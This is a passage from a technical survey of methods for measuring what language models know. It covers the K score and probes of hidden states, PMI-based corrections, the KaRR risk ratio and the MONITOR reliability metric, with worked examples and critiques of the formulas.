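Length normalisation can also overcorrect. In a long name, the first token may be improbable while the rest are almost certain to follow it. If "Bandar Seri Begawan" takes five tokens, the first with a probability of 0.001 and the others close to 1, its average per token is the fifth root of 0.001, or about 0.25. It would then rank above a single-token "Kampala" with a probability of 0.10, even though the model is 100 times more likely to produce "Kampala". In *Evalita-LLM* (2025), a collection of tests in Italian, length normalisation unexpectedly lowered accuracy for most models on tasks where the options differed slightly in length. Length normalisation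 also doesn't correct for synonyms, which split an answer's probability between them.

Another approach is to list all the options in the prompt, labelled A to D, and compare the probabilities the model assigns to the letters. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) describes this format alongside the scoring of full answers. The length of the options then has no direct effect on the comparison. But the prompt contains the correct answer, so the model only needs to recognise it rather than produce it.

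### The K score

BEAR records only whether the true answer comes first. Gekhman and colleagues instead count how many comparisons between a correct and an incorrect answer come out right. This allows several names for the correct answer and gives partial credit. For a question q with a set A of correct answers and a set W of wrong ones, and any method S of scoring an answer:

$$K_q = \frac{1}{|A| \cdot |W|} \sum_{a \in A} \sum_{w \in W} \mathbb{1}[S(q,a) > S(q,w)]$$

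The term in the sum is 1 if the correct answer has the higher score and 0 otherwise. K for the fact is the average of K_q over all wordings of the question. A stricter score, K*, is 1 if every pair is in the right order for every wording and 0 otherwise.

For example, suppose the question about Shakespeare's job has two correct answers, "playwright" and "dramatist", and three wrong ones, "merchant", "lawyer" and "boatman", which makes six pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. Suppose also that the average probabilities per token are 0.49 for "playwright", 0.28 for "merchant", 0.09 for "dramatist", 0.05 for "lawyer" and 0.01 for "boatman". "Playwright" ranks above all three wrong answers, while "dramatist" ranks above two but below "merchant". Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so K_q is 5/6, or 0.83. If this is the only wording, K is also 0.83 and K* is 0. If a second wording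 put all six pairs in order, K would rise to 0.92, but K* would stay at 0.

The result depends on the scoring method. With plain answer probability, "playwright" scores 0.24 and ranks below "merchant" as well, which lowers K_q to 4/6, or 0.67. Random scores would give a K of about 0.5 on average, so 0.67 is less impressive than it may look.

### Scores from outputs and from hidden states

The definition works with any scoring method, so Gekhman and colleagues could use it to compare the knowledge measured from a model's outputs with the knowledge measured from its internal states. They call a score *external* if it uses only the probabilities that the model gives to tokens. They tested three external scores. Two of them, the answer probability and its length-normalised version, reflect how readily the model would produce an answer. For the third, P(True), they give the model the question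 and one proposed answer and ask it whether that answer is correct (A) or incorrect (B). The score is the probability of "A" relative to "B".

An *internal* score can use the model's intermediate computations. At each layer, the model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called its hidden state. Gekhman and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which takes a weighted sum of these numbers, to estimate whether a proposed answer is correct.

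They trained it only on questions that the model had answered correctly, pairing each correct answer with a wrong one drawn from the same model. Training it on correct answers to some questions and wrong answers to others might have taught it to recognise questions that the model finds easy, which would not help it rank different answers to the same question.

The table returns to the Volvo B58 question and shows how each method, applied to Gemma 2 9B, scored six candidate answers.

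| Candidate | Correct | Answer probability | Length-normalised | P(True) | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
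| **K** | | **0.375** | **0.25** | **0.625** | **1** |

The classifier ranks both correct answers above all four wrong ones. But it gives even "Volvo Buses" less than a 50% chance of being correct, so with a 50% cutoff it would have labeled every candidate wrong. The example also shows why the wrong answers need to be hard to tell from correct ones. If the only candidates had been "Volvo" and "BMW engines", all four methods would have ranked them correctly.

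### The hidden-knowledge experiment

Gekhman and colleagues say a model has hidden knowledge when K is higher with an internal score than with any external one. They tested for it in three open models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma 2 9B, using about 1,700 questions. The questions asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author. The answers are hard to guess because each relation has many possible answers, and normally only one is correct.

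For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers from the model. The correct answer was missing from the sample for 64% of the questions, so they added it. They used another model, Qwen2.5 14B, to judge which answers were correct. Exact string matching would have recognised only about 19 to 40% of the correct ones, depending on the relation.

The classifier had a higher average K than any external score for every model and every relation. On average, its K was 40% higher than that of the best external score (for example, 0.70 rather than 0.50). The gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. P(True) was always the best external score, so the models were better at recognising correct answers than at producing them.

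For 9% of the questions, a model never produced the correct answer in 1,000 attempts, but the classifier ranked it above every wrong answer once the researchers had added it to the answers being ranked. The share was 7.2% when counting only questions where the model also gave the correct answer a probability below 0.01.

Choosing the sampled answer that the classifier ranked highest raised accuracy modestly, from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the samples, but guaranteeing that requires already knowing the answer.

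The definition of K averages over all wordings of a question, but the study used only one to save computing time. Its results therefore don't show whether the classifier would rank the answers the same way if the question were worded differently. Another wording might also have produced some of the answers that never appeared. In BELIEF, Llama3-8B's accuracy roughly doubled with the best template for each relation, so an answer that one prompt doesn't produce may not be deeply hidden.

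### Doubts about hidden knowledge

Gekhman and colleagues' definition of hidden knowledge requires an internal score that beats every possible external one, but they tested only three external scores. In *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) show how much the choice of external score matters. They used a simpler internal score, based on the average difference between the hidden states of correct and incorrect answers to 50 questions. Across 12 models and three multiple-choice knowledge tests, it beat an external score based on the probability of each option's text in 34 of 36 comparisons. But when they listed the options with letters and compared the probabilities of the letters, the best version of this external score beat the internal one in all 36, by 3.4 to 26.0 percentage points.

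So whether the same hidden states seem to contain extra knowledge can depend on which output they are compared with. P(True) is closer to the lettered format than answer probability is, but it presents only one candidate at a time. A lettered list might have closed more of the 40% gap, though building one from hundreds of sampled answers would be hard. Armstrong and colleagues also found an exception on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, where the internal score was better for 11 of the 12 models, by up to 41.3 points.

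A model can also appear ignorant because it is biased towards one response. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a very small model 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from its premises. It answered yes every time, although half the conclusions were invalid. But across pairs of one valid and one invalid conclusion, its preference for "yes" over "no" was stronger for the valid one about 89% of the time. Requiring a stronger preference before counting the answer as yes raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. A classifier on the hidden states ordered 96% of the pairs correctly, about 8 percentage points more than the output did. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the classifier's lead was less than one point.

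This bias probably explains little of Gekhman and colleagues' gap, because K compares answers with each other. A model that judges every candidate too generously can still rank them correctly. The exception is a tie, such as the one between "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" at 0.980, because K counts ties as failures.

Another problem, which could matter more, is that a classifier on hidden states may rely on how an answer looks. When Villuri and colleagues had models write their own conclusions, ten simple features of the visible text, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as the hidden states did. But their models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to spot. The wrong names of spouses and record labels in Gekhman and colleagues' study are mostly complete and plausible, so appearance should help much less there.

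Other studies find that hidden states add little to the information available without them. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) measured how often a classifier ranks a correct response above an incorrect one. Adding hidden states to the output information improved this rate by 0.2 to 6 percentage points. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), hidden states improved predictions of correctness by at most about 3 points over features of the prompt, which was within the noise. That paper argues that a model need not represent whether its answer is correct, because correctness depends on the world as well as the model. Both studies compare answers across different questions, so the difficulty of each question already helps predict correctness. Difficulty doesn't help rank answers to a single question, so these small gains don't rule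 out a larger one in K.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, test whether a model's hidden states predict its correctness better than another model's do. They trained classifiers to predict whether, for example, Llama would answer a question correctly. One classifier read Llama's hidden state after the question, before any answer, and others read Gemma's or Qwen's after the same question. If Gemma's states predict Llama's mistakes just as well, the prediction probably relies on the question's difficulty, not on anything specific to Llama.

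On the full sets of factual questions, a model's own states predicted its correctness no better than another model's states did for two of the three models. The third, Gemma, had an advantage, but its states were also the best at predicting the other models' correctness, so they may simply represent questions better. The models were right or wrong together on about 80% of these questions, which could conceal a real difference, so Ashuach and colleagues looked separately at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. Each model's own states were slightly better on these questions in all three factual datasets, closing about 5% of the gap between the best other model's score and a perfect score. They had no advantage on mathematical problems.

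The result supports the idea that hidden states contain some information about a model's own factual memory, but it doesn't directly test the 40% gap. Ashuach and colleagues' classifiers predict success from the question alone, while Gekhman and colleagues' classifier ranks particular answers. If another model's hidden states ranked those answers equally well, that wouldn't refute hidden knowledge, since both models may have learned that Volvo Buses makes the B58. A better test would use a model that had never seen the fact. If its hidden states also ranked "Volvo Buses" first, the ranking would reflect how plausible the answer sounds rather than knowledge of the fact.

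## Comparing an answer's probability with and without the subject or the relation

### Lucky guesses and pointwise mutual information

A model can rank the correct answer first without having learned the fact. A model that guesses the native language of the actor Jean Marais from his French-sounding name would give the same answer for an invented person called Jean Moreau. Templates can also lead to lucky guesses. Dong and colleagues cite a finding that models give "America" the highest probability after "[X]'s birthplace is", whatever name replaces X, so they appear to know the birthplace of every American.

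One remedy is to leave guessable facts out of the test, but Dong and colleagues object that this restricts its coverage. Another is to keep the fact and check how much the answer's probability depends on the information in the prompt. The usual measure is pointwise mutual information (PMI). For a text x and an answer y:

$$\text{PMI}(x, y) = \log \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y)}$$

The fraction is how many times as probable the answer is when the model has x as when it doesn't. Suppose a model gives "French" a probability of 0.60 when the question names Marais and 0.10 when it names nobody. The answer is six times as probable with the name, so the PMI is log 6. If the name made no difference, the fraction would be 1 and the PMI would be 0.

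Feldman, Davison and Rush (2019), in *Commonsense Knowledge Mining from Pretrained Models*, applied this idea to triples such as (ferret, at location, pet store). They turned each triple into a sentence, "You are likely to find a ferret in the pet store", and had BERT-large estimate the probability of "pet store" twice, once with "ferret" visible and once with it hidden. In the notation for triples, their measure is:

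$$\text{PMI}(o, s \mid r) = \log P(o \mid s, r) - \log P(o \mid r)$$

The rest of the sentence is the same both times, so an answer doesn't score higher just because the template makes it likely. They also made the reverse comparison, predicting "ferret" with and without "pet store", and averaged the two.

Feldman and colleagues multiplied the first term by a weight λ. Two people rated the 100 triples that scored highest among 3,000 candidates from Wikipedia, and gave them an average of 3.00 out of 4. The best of three models trained on 100,000 known triples reached 2.61. Feldman and colleagues used λ = 4, which makes the score equal to the PMI plus three times the logarithm of the plain answer probability. They picked this weight by comparing the quality of the top triples at ten settings, so 3.00 may be slightly too high. But in a second test, where they chose the weight without using the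 correct labels, the best value was 1.55, which is also above 1. Plain PMI seems to discard useful information about how probable the answer is.

### Surface form competition

Dividing by a baseline also helps with answers that have several names. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, describe how different strings with the same meaning compete for a limited amount of probability. They asked GPT-3 for the most populous nation in North America, and of the options "USA" and "Canada", it gave "USA" the higher probability. When they replaced "USA" with "U.S. of A.", "Canada" had the higher probability. The order changed because GPT-3 gives "U.S. of A." a low probability in almost any text, since people rarely write it.

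The correction divides each option's probability after the question by its probability without the question. Suppose "U.S. of A." has a probability of 0.0001 after the question and 0.000002 without it, while "Canada" has 0.02 and 0.01. The question makes "U.S. of A." 50 times as probable and "Canada" only twice as probable, so the correct answer, "U.S. of A.", scores higher.

Holtzman and colleagues found that the result depends on what "without the question" means. When they gave the model no context at all, the estimates of P(y) varied wildly, because GPT-2 and GPT-3 had not learned to judge how probable an isolated fragment is. They therefore kept a short piece of text that indicates the type of task. For "The bar closed because", with the options "it was crowded" and "it was 3am", the baseline prompt is just "because". They call the result *domain conditional PMI*:

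$$\text{PMI}_{\text{DC}} = \log \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x_{\text{domain}})}$$

The table shows the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model on five multiple-choice tests, as percentages, with three ways to score the options.

| Test | Plain probability | Length-normalised | Divided by baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA (causes and effects) | 85.2 | 82.8 | 89.2 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
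| CommonsenseQA | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| ARC-Easy (science) | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

The correction raised accuracy by almost 25 points on OpenBookQA but lowered it by 10 on ARC-Easy, although both consist of science questions, so using a baseline is not a safe default. Holtzman and colleagues also used the baseline only to rank the options for a single question. A measure of whether a model knows a fact has to compare the ratio with a fixed threshold, which works only if a ratio of, say, 20 means roughly the same for every fact.

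### The definition of KaRR

Feldman and colleagues' baseline hides the subject and keeps the relation. This exposes the "America" guess, which depends only on the template, but not an answer that the model associates with the subject whatever the question. For example, a model might continue almost any sentence about Shakespeare with "playwright", including one about his father's job. KaRR, the Knowledge Assessment Risk Ratio, uses a baseline for each of these cases.

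The name comes from medical statistics, where a risk ratio compares how often an outcome occurs in people who were exposed to something and in people who were not. In KaRR the outcome is the correct answer, and the exposure is the presence of the relation or the subject in the prompt. Dong and colleagues define one ratio for each:

$$\text{KaRR}_r = \frac{P(o \mid s, r)}{P(o \mid s)} \qquad \text{KaRR}_s = \frac{P(o \mid s, r)}{P(o \mid r)}$$

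Both have the same numerator, the probability of the correct object when the prompt specifies both the subject and the relation. The baseline P(o | s) is the average probability of the object over all relations, with the subject fixed. For Shakespeare and "playwright", it includes prompts such as "Shakespeare married a". The baseline P(o | r) is the average over all subjects, with the relation fixed, and includes "Dante worked as a" and "Thomas Edison worked as a". The final score is the geometric mean of the two ratios:

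$$\text{KaRR} = \sqrt{\text{KaRR}_r \cdot \text{KaRR}_s}$$

Taking the logarithm shows how KaRR relates to the earlier measures:

$$\log \text{KaRR} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\log \frac{P(o \mid s, r)}{P(o \mid s)} + \log \frac{P(o \mid s, r)}{P(o \mid r)}\right]$$

The first term in the brackets is the PMI between the object and the relation for a given subject. The second is the PMI between the object and the subject for a given relation, which is Feldman and colleagues' measure without the weight. The logarithm of KaRR is therefore the average of two conditional PMIs.

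Because KaRR is an average of two ratios, a high value for one can make up for a low value for the other. Suppose a model gives "America" a probability of 0.30 as anyone's birthplace. KaRR_s is then 1, because the subject makes no difference. But if "America" has a probability of only 0.0005 in other sentences about the same person, KaRR_r is 600 and KaRR is 24.5. Dong and colleagues count a fact as known when KaRR exceeds 22, so this guess would count as known. Requiring both ratios to be high would prevent that. Few false facts passed in their test, so such large imbalances may be rare.

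### From prompts to a probability

The probabilities in the definition refer to entities and relations, but a model only gives probabilities for text. Dong and colleagues connect the two with a graphical model, a diagram of which quantities depend on which others. The subject, relation and object are hidden variables. Each produces text that we can observe, and there are three kinds of text:

- α expresses the subject alone, such as "Swan of Avon".
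- β expresses the subject and the relation, such as "Swan of Avon worked as a".
- γ expresses the whole fact, such as "Swan of Avon worked as a playwright".

To compute P(o | s, r), we combine every alias of the subject with every template for the relation, which gives a set of prompts β₁, β₂ and so on. For each prompt, we add up the probabilities of the object's aliases, such as "playwright" and "dramatist". Then we take a weighted average over the prompts:

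$$P(o \mid s, r) = \sum_{k} w_k \sum_{j} P(a_j \mid \beta_k)$$

Here aⱼ is an alias of the object and wₖ is the weight of prompt βₖ. The weight depends on how probable the model finds the text of the prompt itself, so common wordings count for more than rare ones. An example with invented numbers shows the effect:

| Prompt | Weight | Probability of "playwright" or "dramatist" |
|---|---|---|
| William Shakespeare worked as a | 0.70 | 0.33 |
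| Shakespeare's job was a | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Swan of Avon's job was a | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The weighted average is 0.287, while a plain average would be 0.18. If the model never produced a correct answer after the nickname, the weighted average would still be 0.287 to three decimal places. The "boatman" failure that Dong and colleagues use to introduce KaRR would therefore hardly affect the score. This is reasonable for someone who wants to know how a model handles typical text, in which few people call Shakespeare the Swan of Avon. But a high KaRR doesn't mean that the model is correct in every wording, which ParaRel's strict score requires. The weights also favour short prompts, because every additional token lowers the probability of the text.

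*Statistical Knowledge Assessment for Generative Language Models* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the KaRR paper, gives the detailed formulas in an appendix, which treats the weights differently. For a proper average, the weights for each subject must add up to 1, which requires dividing each prompt's probability by the total for that subject's prompts. The appendix skips this step and instead treats all subjects as equally likely, so the probability of the subject's name remains in the score.

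For example, suppose a model gives "playwright" a probability of 0.30 for any subject, so that KaRR_s should be 1. If the model assigns "William Shakespeare worked as a" 100 times the probability it assigns the same text with the baseline names, the printed formula gives a KaRR_s of 100. Famous subjects would then seem better known than they are, and obscure subjects less well known than they are. The program that produced the published scores may handle the weights correctly, but anyone who implements KaRR from the appendix should normalise the weights.

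### Estimating the baselines

Averaging over every possible subject would take far too long, so Dong and colleagues estimate the baselines from a random sample, by default of size K = 4. They report that scores from smaller samples agreed only weakly with human ratings.

Four subjects is a very small sample for a probability that varies so much between subjects. Suppose one subject in 20 is a playwright, and a model gives "playwright" a probability of 0.40 for these and 0.001 for everyone else. The true baseline is about 0.021. In 81% of samples of four, none of the subjects is a playwright and the estimate is 0.001. A sample with one playwright gives about 0.10. If the answer probability is 0.30 and KaRR_r is 30, the true KaRR is 20.7, just below the threshold of 22, but the two estimates give 95 and 9.5. Whether the fact counts as known therefore depends mainly on which four subjects the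 program drew. These errors go in both directions, so they partly cancel out in a model's overall score, but a developer who wants to find and repair particular facts would need a larger sample.

The baseline without the relation has a more basic problem, because the paper describes it in two ways. The definition averages over relations, as in "Shakespeare married a", but the formula in the appendix uses the probability of the object after the subject alone, such as "William Shakespeare". Yet the same appendix mentions estimating the baselines from a sample, and its notation suggests that this includes a sample of relations.

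The difference matters because a bare name is more likely to be followed by "was", "'s" or a comma than by an occupation, so "playwright" has a low probability there for purely grammatical reasons. Suppose the answer probability is 0.30 and P(o | r) is 0.02. If averaging over relations makes P(o | s) 0.02, KaRR is 15 and the fact counts as unknown. If P(o | s) is instead the probability right after the bare name, and that is 0.00002, KaRR is 474. Holtzman and colleagues kept a word like "because" in their baseline because of the same instability.

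The results are consistent with a very low baseline of this kind. For all 20 models that Dong and colleagues tested, more facts passed on KaRR_r alone than on KaRR_s alone, usually at least twice as many. Another possible explanation is that naming the relation raises the answer's probability more than naming the subject does, because the relation indicates what type of answer is needed.

Removing part of a prompt can remove more or less than intended. In *How Pre-trained Language Models Capture Factual Knowledge?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2022) hid words in Wikipedia sentences and measured how far the correct answer dropped in the model's ranking. In one example, the model had to fill in Columbus's date of death in a sentence that also gave his date of birth and called him an Italian explorer. In some tests they hid the words that determine the answer, here "Columbus" and "died", and in others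 they hid the words next to the gap, "died" and "was".

Li and colleagues scored a correct answer as 1 if the model ranked it first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third and so on, with 0 for anything below 100th place. For BERT-large, hiding the words that determine the answer lowered the average score by 0.16, compared with 0.41 for hiding the adjacent words and 0.10 for hiding random words. The three effects ranked in the same order for all eight models. Li and colleagues conclude that these models rely too much on nearby words and too little on the words that determine the fact.

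That conclusion may be too strong. Removing "died" and "was" can cause a large drop because the sentence no longer makes clear that the gap needs a date. The drop can be small without "Columbus" because the remaining text still describes an Italian explorer born in 1451, who is not hard to identify. KaRR avoids some of this problem because its prompts are short and it replaces the subject with another one instead of hiding it, but the bare-name baseline would reintroduce the problem.

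### The test suite

Dong and colleagues built tests for all 600 English relations in T-REx, while LAMA and ParaRel cover about 40 each. To write the templates, they took the relations' aliases from Wikidata, added slots for the subject and object, and corrected the grammar with a language model. Two people then checked and edited the results. This produced 3,488 templates, or almost six per relation.

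On average, a subject has far fewer names than a relation has templates. The suite contains about 1.35 million names for 968,000 subjects, or 1.4 each, and a large share of entities have only one. The 50 most frequent subjects average 7.6 names. So for many obscure subjects, KaRR varies the template but not the name.

Dong and colleagues drew up to 20 facts from each relation, for a total of 10,691, which gives rare relations a lot of influence. The 250 most common relations account for 99.6% of the facts in the full collection, but they can supply at most 5,000 of the sampled facts. At least 53% of the sample must therefore come from the other 350 relations, which make up 0.4% of the collection. The result describes how widely a model's knowledge extends across kinds of relations, but it is a poor estimate of how often the model would be right about a fact drawn at random from Wikipedia.

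A model's overall score is the percentage of these facts with a KaRR above 22. Dong and colleagues also call this percentage a KaRR score, so it can be confused with the KaRR of a single fact. A model with a KaRR score of 20 has a KaRR above 22 on a fifth of the facts.

The threshold of 22 was chosen so that the share of facts GPT2-XL passes would match human judgments, but the facts that pass may not be the ones people judged the model to know. A threshold fitted to one model may also be too strict or too lenient for another. Some training methods make a model concentrate its probability on fewer answers, which can change these ratios even if the model learns no new facts.

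### Three hypothetical facts

Three sets of invented probabilities show how the threshold works:

| Fact | Answer probability | Baseline without relation | Baseline without subject | KaRR_r | KaRR_s | KaRR | Above 22? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 30 | 15 | 21.2 | no |
| B | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 3 | 45 | 11.6 | no |
| C | 0.002 | 0.00001 | 0.00005 | 200 | 40 | 89.4 | yes |

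Fact A falls just short of the threshold. The correct answer is 30 times as probable as it is without the relation and 15 times as probable as it is without the subject.

For fact B, the model gives the correct answer 90% of the time, yet the fact counts as unknown. The reason is that the answer is also common in other sentences about the subject. Paris, for example, comes up in many sentences about France that have nothing to do with its capital. Even if the model gave the correct answer with complete certainty, KaRR would only rise to 12.9. In general, the answer probability can't exceed 1, so KaRR can't exceed

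$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{P(o \mid s) \cdot P(o \mid r)}}$$

A fact can pass the threshold only if the product of the two baselines is below 1/484, or about 0.002. This is a problem for relations with few possible answers. If 60% of a relation's subjects have the same answer and the model's probabilities reflect this, P(o | r) is about 0.6. The other baseline must then be below 0.0034 for the fact to pass, even if the model gives the correct answer a probability of 1.

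Fact C counts as known under KaRR, even though the model would give the correct answer only about twice in 1,000 attempts. One argument for counting it is that the correct answer is 200 times as probable with the relation as without it, and 40 times as probable with the subject as without it, so the model may well have stored a trace of the fact. In that respect, KaRR resembles the search for hidden knowledge. But Dong and colleagues present KaRR as a measure of reliability, and no user could rely on the model for this fact.

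Dong and colleagues also tested a simpler score, K-Prompts, which averages the plain answer probability over several prompts and counts a fact as known if the average is above 0.13. If the averages match the first column of numbers in the table, K-Prompts gives the opposite result for all three facts, counting A and B as known and C as unknown.

An example in minkarr, a fork of Dong and colleagues' code, computes a KaRR of 3.34 for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on the triple (France, capital, Paris), so the fact counts as unknown. We can't tell from the score alone whether GPT-2 gave "Paris" a low probability as the capital or the baselines were high because "Paris" is common in text about France. Only the three underlying probabilities can distinguish these cases, so it would help to report them alongside KaRR.

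### Dividing and subtracting

In a discussion of causal effects, Dong and colleagues argue that subtracting the baseline from the answer probability, instead of dividing by it, would change only the value of the threshold. Facts B and C show that this is wrong. With division, their KaRR_r values are 3 and 200, so C ranks far above B. With subtraction, they are 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 and 0.002 − 0.00001 = 0.00199, so B ranks far above C. Averaging the differences for both baselines gives 0.74 and 0.00197, which keeps B above C. Changing the threshold can't reverse the order of two facts, so any threshold on the differences that accepts C also accepts B.

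The remark does hold for facts with the same baseline. If P is the answer probability, B the baseline and t the threshold for the ratio, then:

$$\frac{P}{B} > t \quad \Longleftrightarrow \quad P - B > (t - 1)\,B$$

The equivalent threshold for the difference therefore depends on the baseline. With t = 22, the difference has to exceed only 0.00021 if the baseline is 0.00001, but 6.3 if the baseline is 0.30, which is impossible for a difference between two probabilities.

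A ratio can detect small traces of knowledge about rare answers, but it can also magnify tiny errors in the baseline. A difference gives most weight to facts where the information in the prompt changes the answer the model would give. It would be better for measuring how reliable a model's answers are, although, like a ratio, it can be small even for a fact the model always gets right if the baseline is high. Feldman and colleagues' weight λ is a compromise between a ratio and the plain probability.

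### Guesses that depend on both subject and relation

KaRR doesn't fully solve the Jean Marais problem either. To guess "French", a model needs both the name, which suggests France, and the relation, which requires a language. Each baseline removes one of these, so both baselines are low. Suppose a model gives "French" a probability of 0.80 as Marais's native language. Its average probability might be 0.02 over other relations, because most of them don't take a language or nationality as an answer, and 0.05 over other people's native languages. KaRR_r is then 40, KaRR_s is 16, and KaRR is 25.3, which is above the threshold, so the guess counts as knowledge.

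Dong and colleagues also rely on aliases to reduce such guesses. An alias helps when it lacks the hint, but many subjects have only one name in the suite, and a French actor's other names will often sound French too. A more direct check would compare Marais with invented people whose names sound French. If the model gives "French" a probability of 0.75 for them, the ratio is only 1.07, so the model has learned little about Marais in particular. Someone would have to decide which hints matter for each relation, which would be hard to do for 600 of them.

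### Costs and access

KaRR requires many more computations than a test with one prompt per fact. With an average of 5.8 templates and 1.4 names, a subject has about eight prompts. Four replacement subjects bring the total to about 40 prompts per fact, or more than 400,000 for the whole test. These totals exclude the baseline without the relation and any alternative names for the answer. Famous subjects need several times as many prompts. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this limits how far the method can scale. They also note that it covers only simple triples, not facts that link several entities or require several steps of reasoning.

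KaRR also requires the model's output probabilities, including those for very unlikely answers. Developers of commercial models often don't provide these. Sampling is a poor substitute, because estimating a baseline of 0.00001 would take hundreds of thousands of responses.

Another option is to ask a model to state the probabilities. *PromptNCE* (Woodrow and Piech, 2026) tested this on data from human studies, including one in which people read a word and replied with the first word that came to mind. Of those who read "shove", 94% answered "push", which accounts for 0.05% of answers to all words. The PMI is therefore log(0.94 / 0.0005), or 7.54 with natural logarithms. Woodrow and Piech asked a language model to estimate the two percentages in separate prompts. When they gave it a list of possible answers, adding an "other" category improved its estimates, because the model no longer had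 to divide 100% among the listed words.

The best methods ranked the pairs fairly well, with a correlation of up to 0.78 with the true PMI. In two of the three datasets, the baseline was the main source of error, because the model had to guess how common an answer was in a particular study. The baseline also determined most of the ranking. In the word study, ordering the pairs by the answer's overall frequency alone gave a correlation of 0.86. KaRR similarly tends to favour rare answers, because it divides by how common they are.

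However, Woodrow and Piech's method can't supply the probabilities KaRR needs, because it prompts the model to estimate how people behave. KaRR uses the probability the model assigns to an answer, which may differ from the estimate of that probability the model writes in its output.

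## Comparing probabilities in helpful and misleading contexts

KaRR compares the probability of an answer with and without part of the prompt. Wang and colleagues' metric, MONITOR, compares the answer's probability across prompts that contain the correct answer, a wrong answer or neither.

### One word before the question

Wang and colleagues first measured how such additions affect accuracy. They took the 931 "country" facts from their wording test and put the name of a country in front of each question. The name was either the correct answer, as in "Switzerland. Which country is the location of Cunter?", or a wrong one, as in "England. Which country is the location of Cunter?" The table shows the percentage accuracy of five of the 12 models.

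| Model | Question alone | Correct country first | Wrong country first |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ-3b | 35.38 | 79.05 | 24.30 |
| Vicuna-7b | 82.71 | 99.67 | 16.71 |
| WizardLM-13b | 85.61 | 55.75 | 47.09 |
| Flan-UL2 | 33.44 | 47.58 | 33.19 |
| LLaMa-30b-instruct | 90.76 | 99.46 | 47.78 |

The correct country raised accuracy by up to 43.67 points (BLOOMZ-3b), and the wrong country lowered it by up to 66.00 points (Vicuna-7b). Flan-UL2 lost only 0.25 points, but it was wrong about two thirds of the time with or without the misleading word.

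WizardLM-13b lost almost 30 points when the prompt contained the correct answer. The drop can hardly reflect a loss of knowledge. Perhaps the odd opening word led the model to respond in a form that didn't match the expected answer.

The preprint, *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Model Knowledge* (Wang, Haddow and colleagues, 2023), reports that Vicuna-7b's accuracy fell by 56.54 points. Both versions report the same accuracy after a wrong country, but the preprint measures the fall from 73.25%, while the published version measures it from 82.71%. The lower figure is the model's average over seven wordings in the earlier test, so the published version probably uses a single wording that suited the model better.

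### The steps in MONITOR

MONITOR starts from a *primary anchor*, the probability a model assigns to the correct answer when the prompt already contains it. In Wang and colleagues' illustration, "Switzerland" has a probability of 0.9117 after the prompt "Switzerland. Which country is the location of Cunter?" MONITOR then measures how far the probability moves from this anchor under two other kinds of prompt.

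The *prompt-framing degree* (PFD) is the average distance between the primary anchor and the answer's probability after R differently worded questions, with nothing in front of them:

$$\text{PFD} = \frac{1}{R} \sum_{j=1}^{R} \frac{1}{L} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \left| P(o \mid s, r, i^+)_l - P(o \mid s, r_j)_l \right|$$

Here i⁺ is the correct answer in front of the question, rⱼ is the j-th wording, and l counts the L tokens of the answer. The *interference-relevance degree* (IRD) is the average distance between the primary anchor and the answer's probability after M misleading words, written i⁻:

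$$\text{IRD} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{1}{L} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \left| P(o \mid s, r, i^+)_l - P(o \mid s, r, i^-_m)_l \right|$$

Both distances lie between 0 and 1. MONITOR combines them for each fact c, adds up the results and divides by the sum of the primary anchors A:

$$\text{MONITOR} = \frac{\sum_c \sqrt{0.33\,\text{PFD}_c^2 + 0.33\,\text{IRD}_c^2 + 0.33\,\text{PFD}_c\,\text{IRD}_c}}{\sum_c A_c}$$

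A lower score is better. The three weights of 0.33 are a default choice, and Wang and colleagues say they need further study. If PFD and IRD are equal, the square root is almost the same as either one. The division makes the score relative to the anchor, so a drop of 0.10 counts three times as much for a model with an average anchor of 0.30 as for one with 0.90.

Each distance is an average over the answer's tokens, which makes long names look more stable than short ones. If a model gives a single-token answer a probability of 0.9 with help and 0.1 under all other prompts, MONITOR is about 0.88. Now suppose the answer has four tokens, where the first has the same probabilities and the other three are almost certain given the first. The probability of the whole answer still falls from 0.9 to 0.1, but the average distance per token is only 0.2 and the average anchor rises to 0.975, so MONITOR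 is about 0.20.

### The official language of Haiti

Wang and colleagues illustrate the metric with Vicuna-7b and BLOOMZ-3b, which both answered "French" to three prompts about Haiti. These are the probabilities they gave to that answer:

| Prompt | Vicuna-7b | BLOOMZ-3b |
|---|---|---|
| French. What language is the official language of Haiti? | 0.928 | 0.761 |
| What language is considered the national language of Haiti? | 0.849 | 0.527 |
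| Irish. What language is the official language of Haiti? | 0.622 | 0.411 |

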